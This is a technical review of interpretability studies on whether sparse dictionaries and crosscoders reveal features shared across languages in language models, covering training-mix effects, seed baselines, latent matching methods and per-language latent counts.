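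A small number of latents may account for much of the fall in the last layers, where Harrasse and colleagues found a few latents that each fire on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. The tokens they miss are mostly at the start of a sequence, where the language may not yet be clear. Suppose ten latents fire on each token, about the number the training aimed for. If one of them is a language latent with an entropy of 0 and the other nine score 0.9, the weighted score drops to 0.81, even if the layer has only five such language latents out of 24,576.

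These latents affect the model's output language, since the researchers could switch it by suppressing the latents for one language and activating those for another. So the late fall probably reflects something real about how the model determines its output language, though it is weak evidence of what share of the latents are language-specific.

Llama 3.2 1B is a clearer case of the dictionary distorting the score. GPU memory limited its transcoder to about four latents per dimension, compared with 32 for the small models. The sharing score jumps in the last layer, and Harrasse and colleagues think this may be due to how the transcoder trained. They found latents in that layer that fire at very small values. These activations change the score a lot but affect the reconstruction only slightly, so explained variance would hardly reveal the problem.

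The results also depend on the kind of word being predicted, which the layer averages don't show. Harrasse and colleagues used attribution graphs, the kind of pruned diagram Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude, to trace which latents led to particular predictions. For "I prefer drinking tea to drinking", where the next word is a noun, all five languages shared groups of latents in the middle layers, even in the 90% English model. For "It was a piece" and the French "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), where the next word is a preposition, the latents were mostly specific to one language under every mix.

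Prepositions differ a lot between languages, so a model may well handle them separately. Absorption could also produce this result. Prepositions are so frequent that each language's version would easily get its own latent in a balanced dictionary, and those latents could activate in place of a general one. The attribution graphs are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Overlap with English

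Harrasse and colleagues also calculated how many of the latents they class as specific to one language are also assigned to another language. About 77% of the latents assigned to each of the other languages are also assigned to English in the 20% English model, compared with about 84% in the 90% English model. The four other languages overlap more with one another than with English in the 20% model, at an average of 89%, but the difference almost disappears in the 90% model. The researchers describe the change as convergence towards an English-dominated set of features.

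The paper's numbers fit this description only in part. The gap between the two averages shrinks from 12 points to nearly zero, while the overlap with English rises by only 7 points. The other 5 points or so must come from German, French, Arabic and Chinese sharing less with one another. Oddly, Chinese and Arabic overlap by 86.6% in the 90% English model, while French and German overlap by only 78.1%, although they have a common script and many related words.

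In another test, they found no bias towards English. For the latents that contributed to a correct answer, they compared each decoder direction with the model's output vectors for the answer in the prompt's own language and for its English translation. The two output vectors ranked about equally high at all layers and under all four mixes. A latent could belong to both languages' sets without pointing towards English words, so the results are compatible. But they cast doubt on describing whatever the languages share as "English-dominated".

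The larger problem is the contradiction noted earlier: under the rule as printed, the overlap between any two languages should be close to zero.

The code may instead have tested the reverse condition, whether a latent fires in at least half of a language's sequences. With sequences of 16 tokens, a latent that fires independently on 4.2% of tokens would pass. Many widely shared latents could then belong to all five sets, and overlaps of around 80% would be possible. The figures would measure how much languages share frequent latents, and "language-specific" would be the wrong label for them. But this explanation also has a problem, because the paper finds that most latents that fire on more than 5% of tokens in the 20% English model are concentrated in one language. The sets of frequent latents should therefore not overlap by as much as 77% to 89%.

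It is also unclear what text the researchers used for this count. They describe the data as statistics saved during transcoder training "with varying English proportions in the training data". That phrase could refer to the models' training text, with the transcoders still running on balanced text, or it could mean that the researchers counted each model's latents on that model's own language mix.

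The second possibility could create the rise from 77% to 84% without any change in the models. The rule requires a latent to fire on at least 3% of all tokens, which becomes harder for an Arabic-only latent as the English share of the counting text grows. The latent has to fire on 15% of Arabic tokens if the text is balanced, 24% if it is half English and 40% if it is 70% English. At 90% English, it can't qualify. The Arabic set would lose the latents it doesn't share with English, so a larger percentage of the remaining latents would be shared.

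The paper does not make clear which rule or text produced the overlap figures. The code and transcoders are public, so anyone could recompute the overlaps under each reading. Until someone does, the figures are not good evidence that English-heavy training makes a model's features converge, and they shouldn't be compared with overlaps from other studies.

### The Arabic antonym

The study's best evidence about individual languages comes from a prompt that asks for the opposite of "men". Harrasse and colleagues gave the models this prompt in all five languages. When a model answers correctly, its attribution graph contains a group of latents for men and women that leads to the answer "women". The researchers call such a group a cluster and assemble it by hand from latents whose descriptions and strongest examples look similar.

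In the 90% English model, the cluster is missing from the Arabic graph and the model gets the answer wrong. In the 70% model, the cluster is again missing where the model fails, and only English activates it strongly enough. The cluster appears in the Arabic graph in models with 50% English or less. In the 20% model, it appears in the graphs for more languages, though those for Arabic and Chinese still look weaker than those for languages in Latin script.

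Harrasse and colleagues report that the 90% English model remains competitive at predicting ordinary text in all five languages, so it is not generally weak in Arabic. On this prompt, it seems to have two competing tendencies, one to work out the opposite and one to repeat "men" from the prompt. When the cluster for men and women is weak or missing, the model repeats "men".

To test this, the researchers added the cluster's direction to the model's activations:

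$$v_{\mathrm{int}} = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(f_i)$$

Here $v(f_i)$ is the decoder vector of the *i*-th latent in the cluster, and α is a strength they chose by trying a range of values. They also subtracted the cluster responsible for copying. With suitable strengths, the model gave the right answer in every example where it had failed.

### Why the Arabic failure points to the model

The 90% English model answers the Arabic prompt incorrectly whether or not anyone trains a transcoder for it, so there must be some difference between the models to explain.

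The transcoders for the 90% and 50% models have the same width and were trained on equal amounts of Arabic, so a shortage of Arabic in the transcoders' training text can't explain why the cluster is missing in one and present in the other. If each transcoder had instead been trained on its own model's language mix, the one for the 90% model would have had one fifth as much Arabic as the one for the 50% model, and latents learned mostly from English might have failed to fire on Arabic for that reason alone.

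The transcoder does have latents for men and women. Harrasse and colleagues needed the latents' decoder vectors to steer the model, and those vectors presumably came from the same model's transcoder, where the cluster appears on the English prompt. So the latents contribute too little on the Arabic prompt.

However, "missing" may be too strong a word, because the Arabic cluster may be active in the 90% English model but too weak to appear in the graph. The researchers pruned the graphs to keep only the latents that account for most of the influence on the answer, and they describe the cluster in the failures as either absent or only weakly active. In the comparable experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, only half of the latents that were active in all three languages survived pruning in all three.

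The successful intervention also does not establish that a weak cluster caused the failure. Harrasse and colleagues tried strengths of up to 30, in both directions, and kept the ones that worked. A large enough push towards "women" and away from "men" might produce the right answer even in a model that had failed for a different reason. The experiment does show that the model can turn this direction into the correct Arabic word, which supports the view that the later layers share it across languages. To test the cause, it would help to raise the cluster only to its natural level on the English prompt, or to suppress it in the 50% model and check whether the Arabic answer becomes wrong.

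### Reconstruction quality and Arabic word fragments

A transcoder could also reconstruct Arabic worse than the other languages even though it was trained on equal amounts of each. Harrasse and colleagues stopped training once fewer than ten latents were active on average and explained variance had passed 70%. They report explained variance by layer but not by language. If the five languages contribute equally to the variance, an overall figure of 70% could mean 70% for each, or 80% for four of them and 30% for Arabic.

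In the second case, much of the model's processing of Arabic would be outside the latents, and a cluster could look weak because the transcoder captured it badly. The 90% and 50% models could also have the same total but different imbalances between languages, because the stopping rule applies to all languages together. The researchers also report replacement scores, which estimate how much of the influence on an answer passes through latents and not through the reconstruction error. These scores are between 0.75 and 0.8, but the researchers do not break them down by language either.

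The tokenizer also splits Arabic words into more pieces, averaging 1.97 tokens per word compared with 1.53 for English, so a 16-token snippet holds about eight Arabic words or ten English ones. According to the researchers, 89% of the Arabic fragments have no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones. For example, the Arabic word for "the radar" becomes *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*, which separates the first letter of "radar" from the rest. The early layers have to reassemble such words before the model can use their meaning.

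Harrasse and colleagues measured how strongly the input tokens connect to the clusters that produce the answers. They found weaker connections in languages whose words break into more fragments (a correlation of −0.82, though with only five languages). This could explain why Arabic does worse than French in the same model. It can't by itself explain why the cluster appears when the share of Arabic rises, because the tokenizer doesn't change. Fragmentation and limited Arabic data may well combine, since a model that has seen only 89 million Arabic tokens could be worse at reassembling fragments than one that has seen 440 million.

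A second prompt shows that balanced training doesn't remove the problem. The researchers tested the sentence "Football, cycling, baseball are all" in five languages on the 20% English model, where the model, tokenizer and transcoder were all trained on equal amounts of each language. The model failed only in Arabic, and strengthening the cluster for naming sports again produced the right answer. Neither the model's language mix nor the transcoder's can explain this failure, so fragmentation is the more likely cause.

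Fine-tuning further supported an explanation based on the model. It strengthened the weak latents and the links between them, and improved the reassembly of words in Arabic and German. Reassembly became slightly worse in Chinese, where the researchers suspect that the model memorised more instead of learning general rules.

These results rest on a few hand-picked prompts and clusters. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully examined how sensitive the results are to random seeds, and that the models and transcoders together took thousands of GPU-hours to train. The finding that the middle layers share the most is fairly robust because it recurs across five language mixes and two sets of training text. The point at which the Arabic cluster appears, somewhere between 70% and 50% English, could easily shift if someone retrained the same models.

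## Comparing dictionaries trained separately on different languages or corpora

Even when its training data is balanced, a dictionary trained on several languages must divide a limited number of latents among them. Researchers can avoid this by training a separate dictionary for each language on activations from the same model, so that a Yoruba dictionary uses all its latents for features that occur in Yoruba text. To count shared features, they then have to match latents between the dictionaries. This is difficult because even two dictionaries trained on the same English text can differ in most of their latents.

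### Matching latents by direction

Two dictionaries for the same layer of one model write to the same activation space, so researchers can compare their decoder directions. For latent *i* in dictionary A, the closest latent in dictionary B has a cosine similarity of

$$m_i = \max_j \cos\big(d_i^A,\, d_j^B\big)$$

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts a latent as matched if the cosine is at least 0.7, a common cut-off. Chance would almost never produce such a match. In 4,096 dimensions, the best of 131,072 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.07 with a given latent, although real activations are less evenly spread than random directions.

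Under this rule, several latents in A can share one match in B. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) run the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They count a pair as shared only if both runs produce it and both cosine similarities are above 0.7.

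Gerasimov and colleagues found that, for dictionaries trained on the same text, the first rule and one-to-one pairing select almost the same set of matched latents, with a Jaccard index of 0.978. Such dictionaries probably divide features equally finely, but an English and a Hindi dictionary may not. If the English dictionary has eight latents for a feature that the Hindi one covers with a single latent, the first rule could match all eight, while one-to-one pairing could match at most one.

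Dead latents lower the match rate because their directions were never fitted to anything. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) removes them by keeping only latents whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1. This test uses only the weights, so unlike a firing threshold, it doesn't depend on which language the researchers run through the model.

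The cut-off can miss real matches. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a latent that has counterparts in two dictionaries trained with other random seeds. All three latents respond to the same pattern in text, but the counterparts' cosine similarities to the original are only 0.65 and 0.79. At a cut-off of 0.7, the first would count as a different feature.

Between languages, this problem could be much worse. In the earlier plural example, an English-only dictionary would learn one latent for the sum of the shared direction and the English part. A Hindi dictionary would do the same with the Hindi part. If the shared part has strength *s*, each language part has strength *t*, and all three directions are at right angles, the cosine between the two latents is

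$$\cos = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + t^2}$$

If the shared part and the language-specific part are equally strong, the cosine is 0.5 and the latents don't match, even though the model has a plural direction common to both languages. The cosine reaches 0.7 only when the shared part is about one and a half times as strong as the language-specific part. A low match rate between per-language dictionaries could therefore mean that the model shares few features, or that it shares many but adds something specific to each language.

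Direction matching also works only within one model. Another model may have a different number of dimensions, and even if the number is the same, dimension 17 in one need not correspond to dimension 17 in the other. Two models could represent plurals in the same way and still have plural directions with a cosine near zero.

### Matching latents by activation

Researchers compare different models by matching latents that fire at the same times. They run the same text through both models, record each latent's activation at every position, and correlate the activations of latents from one model with those from the other. Two latents for "percentage sign" will both have high activations at the same places in the text, whatever their directions.

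Models with different tokenizers split the same text differently, so researchers must first align the token positions. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into the shortest stretches that every model's tokens can spell out exactly, and takes each model's activations at the last token of each stretch. Models trained on different languages have no text in common, so researchers have to compare whole sentences with their translations.

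Activation matching also works for two dictionaries of the same model, and it partly avoids the problem of the 0.5 cosine in the plural example. An English-trained plural latent that fires at half strength on Hindi plurals could still correlate well with the Hindi-trained one on Hindi text. If Hindi plurals leave the English-trained latent below its threshold, however, the two won't correlate.

Correlations between latents depend on the text used to compute them. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire on half of all Hindi tokens and never on English. Their correlation is 0 on Hindi text but 0.33 on an even mix of Hindi and English, because both are silent on all the English. Latents can therefore look similar on mixed text only because they fire on the same language.

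Small samples cause false matches too. If a latent fires on only one of 1,000 sentences, it correlates perfectly with any latent in the other dictionary that fires only on that sentence. If the other dictionary has 1,000 latents that each fire on one random sentence, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them matches by coincidence.

### How well two English dictionaries match

The match rate between dictionaries trained on different languages should be compared with the rate for two dictionaries trained on the same language. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Only 30% of latents had a counterpart in the other dictionary for an MLP in Llama 3 8B (about 131,000 latents per dictionary), compared with 42% for Pythia 160M (32,768 latents).

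Training more dictionaries only slowly reduces the share of latents without a counterpart. Among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to word fragments, often in non-English text.

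The baseline varies a lot with the settings. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduce the match rate, while longer training raises it. Dictionaries with ReLU and an L1 penalty match better than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds. The 30% found for Llama 3 8B therefore can't serve as the baseline for studies with other settings.

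Suppose two English dictionaries for the same model, differing only in their seed, match at 30%, while an English and a Hindi dictionary match at 25%. Changing the seed alone leaves 70% of latents unmatched, so only the further drop of 5 percentage points could be due to language. The English-Hindi match rate is still five sixths of the English-English rate. Without that baseline, the 25% match rate would suggest that three quarters of the features are specific to one language.

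The Hindi dictionaries need a baseline of their own. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a training run on English learns latent *i*, and $q_i$ the chance that a run on Hindi does. If runs are independent and each dictionary has *N* latents, the expected match rates are

$$M_{EE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad M_{HH} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i^2, \qquad M_{EH} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i q_i \le \sqrt{M_{EE}\,M_{HH}}$$

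The match rate between languages can't exceed the geometric mean of the two baselines, so dividing by that mean gives a similarity score between 0 and 1. If two Hindi dictionaries matched at 30%, the score in the example would be 0.83. If they matched at 21%, the highest possible rate between the languages would be 25%, so the observed 25% would not be a drop.

In the invented model with 1,000 features, English and Yoruba each use 640 features and share 600 of them, or 94%. If every feature had the same 30% chance of reappearing, the match rate between the two languages would be 28%, and dividing by the 30% baseline would give the correct 94%. This assumes that shared features reach the 0.7 cut-off for a match when they reappear. If each also had an equally strong language-specific part, as in the plural example, none would reach the cut-off and the match rate would be zero.

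The baseline may be lower for languages that the model knows badly. Cho and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, argue that outside text can be partly unlike anything the model was trained on, and report that dictionaries trained on the model's own output agree better between seeds. Text in a language the model has barely seen would be an extreme case of this.

A baseline from identical text in identical order is also slightly unfair, because an English and a Hindi dictionary can't be trained on the same documents. Two dictionaries trained on different samples of English would be a better baseline, and their match rate would probably be below 30%. The two dictionaries in each comparison also need different seeds. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, which could make match rates within that collection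 higher than they would be between independent runs.

### Which latents fail to match

The 30% is an average over latents that differ widely in how often they reappear across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents each for one layer of GPT-2, and for each latent counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. The average latent had a match in about 75% of them. Many latents reappeared in nearly all runs, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

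Latents that almost never reappear fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always do. They are also more superficial. Automatic explanations mention a substring for 39% of them but for only 11% of the stable ones. Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make the total amount of firing about equal. Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents that fire least often tend to lack counterparts, although many unmatched latents fire often.

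In an English-heavy multilingual dictionary, latents for a small language fire rarely over the whole corpus, so they are likely to be among those that change between training runs. A count of Yoruba-specific latents from a single dictionary may therefore depend partly on its random seed, and none of the tests of language mix described so far includes repeated seeds. Latents in the English-only and 21-language suites could be matched by direction because the suites share the same models and layers, but each suite would need a second seed to provide the baseline.

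A latent can lack a match even when the other dictionary captures the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one run, taken together, occupy nearly the same region of activation space as those of another run. They conclude that runs often divide the same region into different directions, much as any two perpendicular axes can describe a plane equally well. If English and Hindi dictionaries differed only in this way, few of their latents would match even though they covered the same features.

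One remedy would be to train several dictionaries per language, keep only the latents that recur within that language, and match those across languages. Gerasimov and colleagues did something similar with one corpus. They pooled latents from many runs, removed duplicates, and used the most reproducible latents to initialize new dictionaries. After brief further training, the new dictionaries were more stable than the originals and reconstructed activations about as well.

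### The effect of the training corpus

Researchers knew that the corpus matters before they had such detailed seed baselines. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents, for the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a small Alibaba model. They used identical settings and 400 million tokens for each dictionary. One dictionary's tokens came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly English text from the web and other sources, and the other's came from LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots.

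| Dictionary's training text | Explained variance on chats | L0 on chats | Explained variance on the Pile | L0 on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 57 | 74.2% | 71 |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 75 | 80.8% | 63 |

Each dictionary used more latents on the other's text and lost about 6 points, a seemingly modest loss. But the dictionaries differed greatly in how well they captured the model's direction separating harmful requests, which it refuses, from harmless ones. A single latent of the chat dictionary approximated this direction better than 32 latents of the Pile dictionary combined. The nearest Pile latent seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb".

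Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile to get one of the dictionary's roughly 32,000 latents. The same argument predicts missing latents for a rare language, and the result shows that explained variance can reveal little about such a gap. They also trained dictionaries on the base model, before chat training. The base-model dictionary trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile, so for this concept the dictionary's training text mattered more than the model version. They trained only one dictionary per corpus and model, so they couldn't say how much two runs on the same corpus would have differed.

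An independent researcher later measured both effects in one set of experiments, with 73 small dictionaries for GPT-2 small. The match rates below are based on the closest decoder direction and are for TopK dictionaries with 12,288 latents at layer 8. Apart from TinyStories, the corpora contain general, mostly English text.

| What differs between the two dictionaries | Latents matched |
|---|---|
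| Seed only, both on OpenWebText | 54.9% |
| Seed only, both on TinyStories | 55.7% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11.5% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6.2% |

Changing the corpus reduced matching more than changing the seed did, and in most cases more than changing the activation rule (43% to 60% matched) or the number of active latents (33% to 56%). On OpenWebText, the match rate between seeds, which serves as the baseline, fell from 83% with 3,072 latents to 66% with 6,144 and 55% with 12,288.

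These results make the Hindi example much harder to interpret. Switching from one general corpus to another lowered the result by about 25 points without any deliberate change of language, five times the hypothetical drop between English and Hindi. If the Hindi text came from Wikipedia and the English text from the wider web, the difference in genre could easily have a larger effect than the difference in language. A fair test would use translations, or at least text from the same source on the same topics. Its baseline would include two English corpora that differ in content as much as the English and Hindi corpora do.

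The dictionaries also need equal amounts of training. Within a single run, only about 70% of a dictionary's latents matched between 100 million and 400 million training tokens, although the loss had hardly changed. A dictionary for a language with a quarter as much text could have fewer matches for this reason alone.

The GPT-2 experiment has only one pair of dictionaries per comparison, so the smaller differences may not mean much. The dictionaries reconstructed activations on one another's corpora reasonably well despite the low match rates. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that different runs can cover the same region with different latents, and is another reason not to read an unmatched latent as a missing feature.

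### Models trained on single languages

Matching features across dictionaries is hardest when the models also differ. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025; presented at the Multilingual Representation Learning workshop) makes such a comparison to find out whether models that have never seen each other's languages still develop similar features. It uses Goldfish, a set of small models for 350 languages, each trained on one language with the same architecture and budget.

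Zhou and Salhan plan to train a dictionary for every layer of each model, using between 5 megabytes and 1 gigabyte of text per language. They would then run translations of the same FLORES-200 sentences through all the models and record how strongly each latent fires on each sentence. For every pair of languages, the Hungarian algorithm would find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total correlation, and the alignment score would be the average correlation of those pairs. They also plan to test whether related languages score higher.

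The paper is an extended abstract and reports no results. Zhou and Salhan write in the official summary that they "propose to analyze" the models. The paper therefore isn't evidence that languages share features, but its design shows how much depends on the baseline.

Zhou and Salhan plan three baselines. In one, they shuffle the sentences for one language, so that a German sentence is no longer paired with its translation. This test is useful because any remaining correlation must come from chance. In another, they shuffle the latents before matching. As described, this would change nothing, because the algorithm finds the best pairing regardless of their order. In the last, they match a model to a shuffled copy of itself, which should give a perfect score and mainly checks that the code works.

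None of these baselines uses a second seed. Without one, a score of 0.3 between English and Turkish could mean that the languages lead to different features, or that two English models would also score 0.3. A full baseline would need two English models trained from different seeds, each with its own dictionary, because both the models' features and the dictionaries' latents can vary from run to run.

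The amount of text could also distort the comparison of related languages. Dictionaries for languages with a gigabyte of text will be better trained than those for languages with 5 megabytes, and may match one another better for that reason. If the languages with a gigabyte are disproportionately European, the effect of relatedness would be hard to separate from the effect of having more text.

Zhou and Salhan's proposed definition of a universal feature has another problem. They link matched latents across languages into clusters and call a cluster universal if it covers at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the languages. But one-to-one pairing between dictionaries of equal size gives every latent a partner in every other language, however weak the correlation. If the clusters simply follow these links, every cluster covers all the languages, so every feature is universal by construction. A minimum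 correlation, set using the shuffled sentences, would fix this. Zhou and Salhan also mention an alternative method that accounts for the strength of the links, which would also help.

### Crosscoders

Matching after training could be unnecessary with a crosscoder, whose sources all use the same latents from the start. As *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) explains, each source has its own encoder and decoder, and training minimises the reconstruction error averaged over the sources. To see whether a latent is shared, researchers compare the lengths of its decoder vectors. For two sources A and B, the relative norm is

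$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{A} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{A} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the latent contributes about equally to both sources, and a value near 0 or 1 means it contributes to only one.

A crosscoder's sources are usually different models or different stages of one model's training, but they can also be languages. In *ChronoLens*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders for each of four multilingual models on English, German, Italian, Polish and Turkish parliamentary text, with a separate encoder and decoder for each language. They used the latents to trace how the languages changed over time, not to count shared features. Each training example combines one sentence per language, and the crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs before selecting the active latents.

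The five sentences have similar lengths but are not translations of one another, which affects any count of shared features. Suppose a model has a single direction for "tax" in English and German, and 1% of sentences in each language mention tax. When one sentence in an example mentions tax, the other usually doesn't. A latent common to both languages would add the "tax" direction to both reconstructions, although it belongs in only one. The best compromise adds half the direction to each, which leaves half of the error. Two latents, one per language, leave no error. Training therefore favours language-specific latents even for a feature that the model shares across languages.

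Translated sentences would instead raise the count of shared features. English "the" and German "der" tend to appear in the same translated pairs, so one latent could reconstruct both, even if the model stored them in unrelated directions. The latent's relative norm would be near 0.5, so it would look shared. Researchers could check the cosine between the two decoders, since both write to the same model's activation space, but they would again have to choose a cut-off.

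A shared dictionary can also create agreement that isn't in the models. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Its latents correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as latents from separate dictionaries matched afterwards. The training loss directly rewards this correlation, because each model's latents also have to reconstruct the other models' activations. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may reflect this effect of the loss.

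Their dictionary retained 96.6% of the explained variance of separate dictionaries when each model ran alone. In the same test, an ordinary crosscoder explained 57% of the variance on average and only 23% for the Gemma model, while separate dictionaries averaged 83%. The crosscoder had learned to choose latents from the sum of all four models' signals. A crosscoder over languages could have the same weakness when researchers give it a sentence without matching sentences in the other languages.

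None of these designs removes the effect of the language mix in the training data. A crosscoder over several models still averages its loss over the training text, so a feature that occurs only in Yoruba is as rare as it would be for an ordinary dictionary. Ognev and colleagues can attach a new model to their dictionary without changing its latents. If that dictionary had been trained only on English text, attaching a model that is excellent at Yoruba wouldn't add any latents for Yoruba grammar.

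Each training example for the parliamentary crosscoders contains one sentence per language, so the mix is balanced even though the full corpus has 6.8 billion tokens of English and 0.7 billion of Turkish. Where a language had too few sentences for a decade, Bhatia and colleagues allowed sentences to repeat, so equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal variety. The crosscoders have no encoder for languages outside the five. A crosscoder trained on the same text as the four separate Tiny Aya dictionaries would also leave out Zulu.

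## Feature surveys with dictionaries trained mainly on English or a few European languages

Researchers who survey a model's multilingual features usually rely on public dictionaries, so they don't choose the mix of languages in the training text. In the most detailed of these surveys, the languages with no listed share of that text had the most latents of their own. This is the opposite of what we would expect if languages that are rare in the training text lacked latents, an effect that should be clearest in surveys of this kind.

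### Latents per language and shares of the training text

Andrylie and colleagues searched EleutherAI's 16 dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B, one per layer, which have about 2 million latents in total. They found 540 latents that fire on more than 10% of one language's tokens and less than half as often in any other language. Another 503 passed the 10% threshold but were shared by two or more languages.

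The paper gives totals in words only for German (13) and Russian (26), but it lists individual latents for nine languages. The German and Russian lists match the stated totals, so the other seven are probably complete too. The researchers also report that each of the five languages in the training corpus has fewer latents than any of the other ten. English must therefore have fewer than Korean's 22, which leaves at least 330 for the other five languages without a list.

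| Language | Share of the dictionaries' training text (by rows) | Language-specific latents |
|---|---|---|
| English | 74.0% | At most 21 |
| German | 8.3% | 13 |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 5 |
| French | 6.8% | 11 |
| Italian | 3.7% | 18 |
| Korean | None listed | 22 |
| Chinese | None listed | 24 |
| Russian | None listed | 26 |
| Japanese | None listed | 33 |
| Vietnamese | None listed | 37 |
| Portuguese, Hindi, Thai, Bulgarian and Turkish | None listed | At least 330 together |

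The five languages that make up the whole listed corpus have at most 68 of the 540 latents, or 13%. Among these five, more text doesn't correspond to more latents either. Spanish has almost twice Italian's share of the corpus but less than a third as many latents.

Andrylie and colleagues connect the counts to Anthropic's finding that frequent concepts are more likely to get a latent, and suggest that training on balanced text would make the counts more even. But that finding predicts more latents for German than for Korean, which the counts don't show, so some other factor must outweigh frequency.

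One possible explanation is that some of the languages are related. Latents common to the Romance languages count as shared, which probably lowers the number of Spanish-specific latents, while Korean and Vietnamese have no close relatives among the 15 languages. But Portuguese has the same relatives as Spanish and no listed share of the text, and it still has more language-specific latents than Spanish, French or Italian.

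The frequency condition may matter more. Suppose a dictionary has 50 German latents that each fire on 2% of German tokens, and a single Thai latent that fires on 60% of Thai tokens. The dictionary covers German better, but only the Thai latent passes the 10% threshold, so the count is one for Thai and zero for German. As a dictionary learns a language in more detail, its latents can become too specialised to pass the threshold, as Andrylie and colleagues suggest for English. They also give examples of English latents that do pass, including one in the last layer that responds to conversation and narrative, and another in the same layer that responds to the structure of formal writing, such as lists and references. Repeating the count with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% would test the idea. If it is right, English and German should overtake Korean as the threshold falls.

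The Korean and Thai counts are probably also the least stable between random seeds, and EleutherAI trained only one dictionary per layer.

### Where the Korean and Russian latents could come from

A dictionary can learn a coarse latent from very little text. By the rule of thumb from Anthropic's dictionaries, one with 131,072 living latents should learn a latent that fires on a tenth of Korean tokens if one training token in 13,000 is Korean. That is about 760,000 Korean tokens in a sample of 10 billion, which stray Korean sentences on pages labelled as English could plausibly supply. A latent that fires on one Korean token in a thousand would need a hundred times as much Korean text. The 10% threshold therefore selects the latents that need the least training text, so the survey can't show whether finer ones are missing.

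The dictionary may have learned some of its Korean latents without Korean text. To see which words a latent promotes, Andrylie and colleagues multiplied its decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into output tokens. One Korean latent in layer 4 mostly promotes "Kim", "Seoul", "Samsung" and "Korean", all in Latin letters. A dictionary could learn such a latent from English news about Korea, and the latent would also fire on Korean text if the model represents the country and the language in similar directions. Other Korean latents, mainly in the last two layers, promote words and syllables in Korean script, which fits better with the dictionary having learned them from Korean text.

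The automatic descriptions of the latents show the same overlap. A language model described a Korean latent in layer 10 as marking terms related to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. But the latent fires on about 27% of Korean tokens and in nearly every Korean example, whatever the topic. When a second model used the description to predict where the latent fires, it found only 4% of the cases. The latent's strongest examples, which include an English sentence about the alphabet's invention, shaped the description. The latent seems to respond to Korean in general and most strongly to text about Korean.

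A Russian latent in the same layer fires on Russian names in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. The researchers tried to identify the language of a sentence by counting how often each language's latents fired on it. This latent helped cause their method to classify a German sentence about a Russian chess player as Russian. The latent could have formed during training on German or English text that mentions Russians.

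Two results suggest that the latents are still meaningful. Their descriptions were 74% accurate on average for both the ten unlisted languages and the five listed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppressing one language's latents raised the model's prediction error mainly in that language.

Suppression was less selective on other tasks. On XWinograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, suppressing the Japanese latents in all layers lowered English accuracy from 81% to 52%, close to chance. The method subtracts a fixed vector at every token, even where the latent is inactive, so suppressing a latent that fires almost only on Japanese can still affect English. Suppressing the latents only in layers 3 to 13 changed accuracy very little.

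### English in the Gemma Scope dictionaries

The same rule gave English the fewest latents of all 15 languages in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Andrylie and colleagues used Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents per layer for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B model. Gemma Scope's training text was mainly English, so a lack of English training data can't explain the low count.

Language identification results show how much the count can differ from what the dictionaries cover. Using the language-specific latents of Gemma 2 9B, the method correctly identified 99% of Korean and Thai sentences but none of the English ones. With Gemma 2 2B, it identified 10% of the English sentences.

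The method apparently labelled most of the English sentences Turkish. For the larger model, it recognised every Turkish sentence, but only 47% of the sentences it labelled Turkish were Turkish. With equal numbers of sentences per language, that means 111 false Turkish labels for every 100 Turkish sentences. The other 13 languages together had only about 25 errors on the same scale, so at least 86 of every 100 English sentences must have been labelled Turkish.

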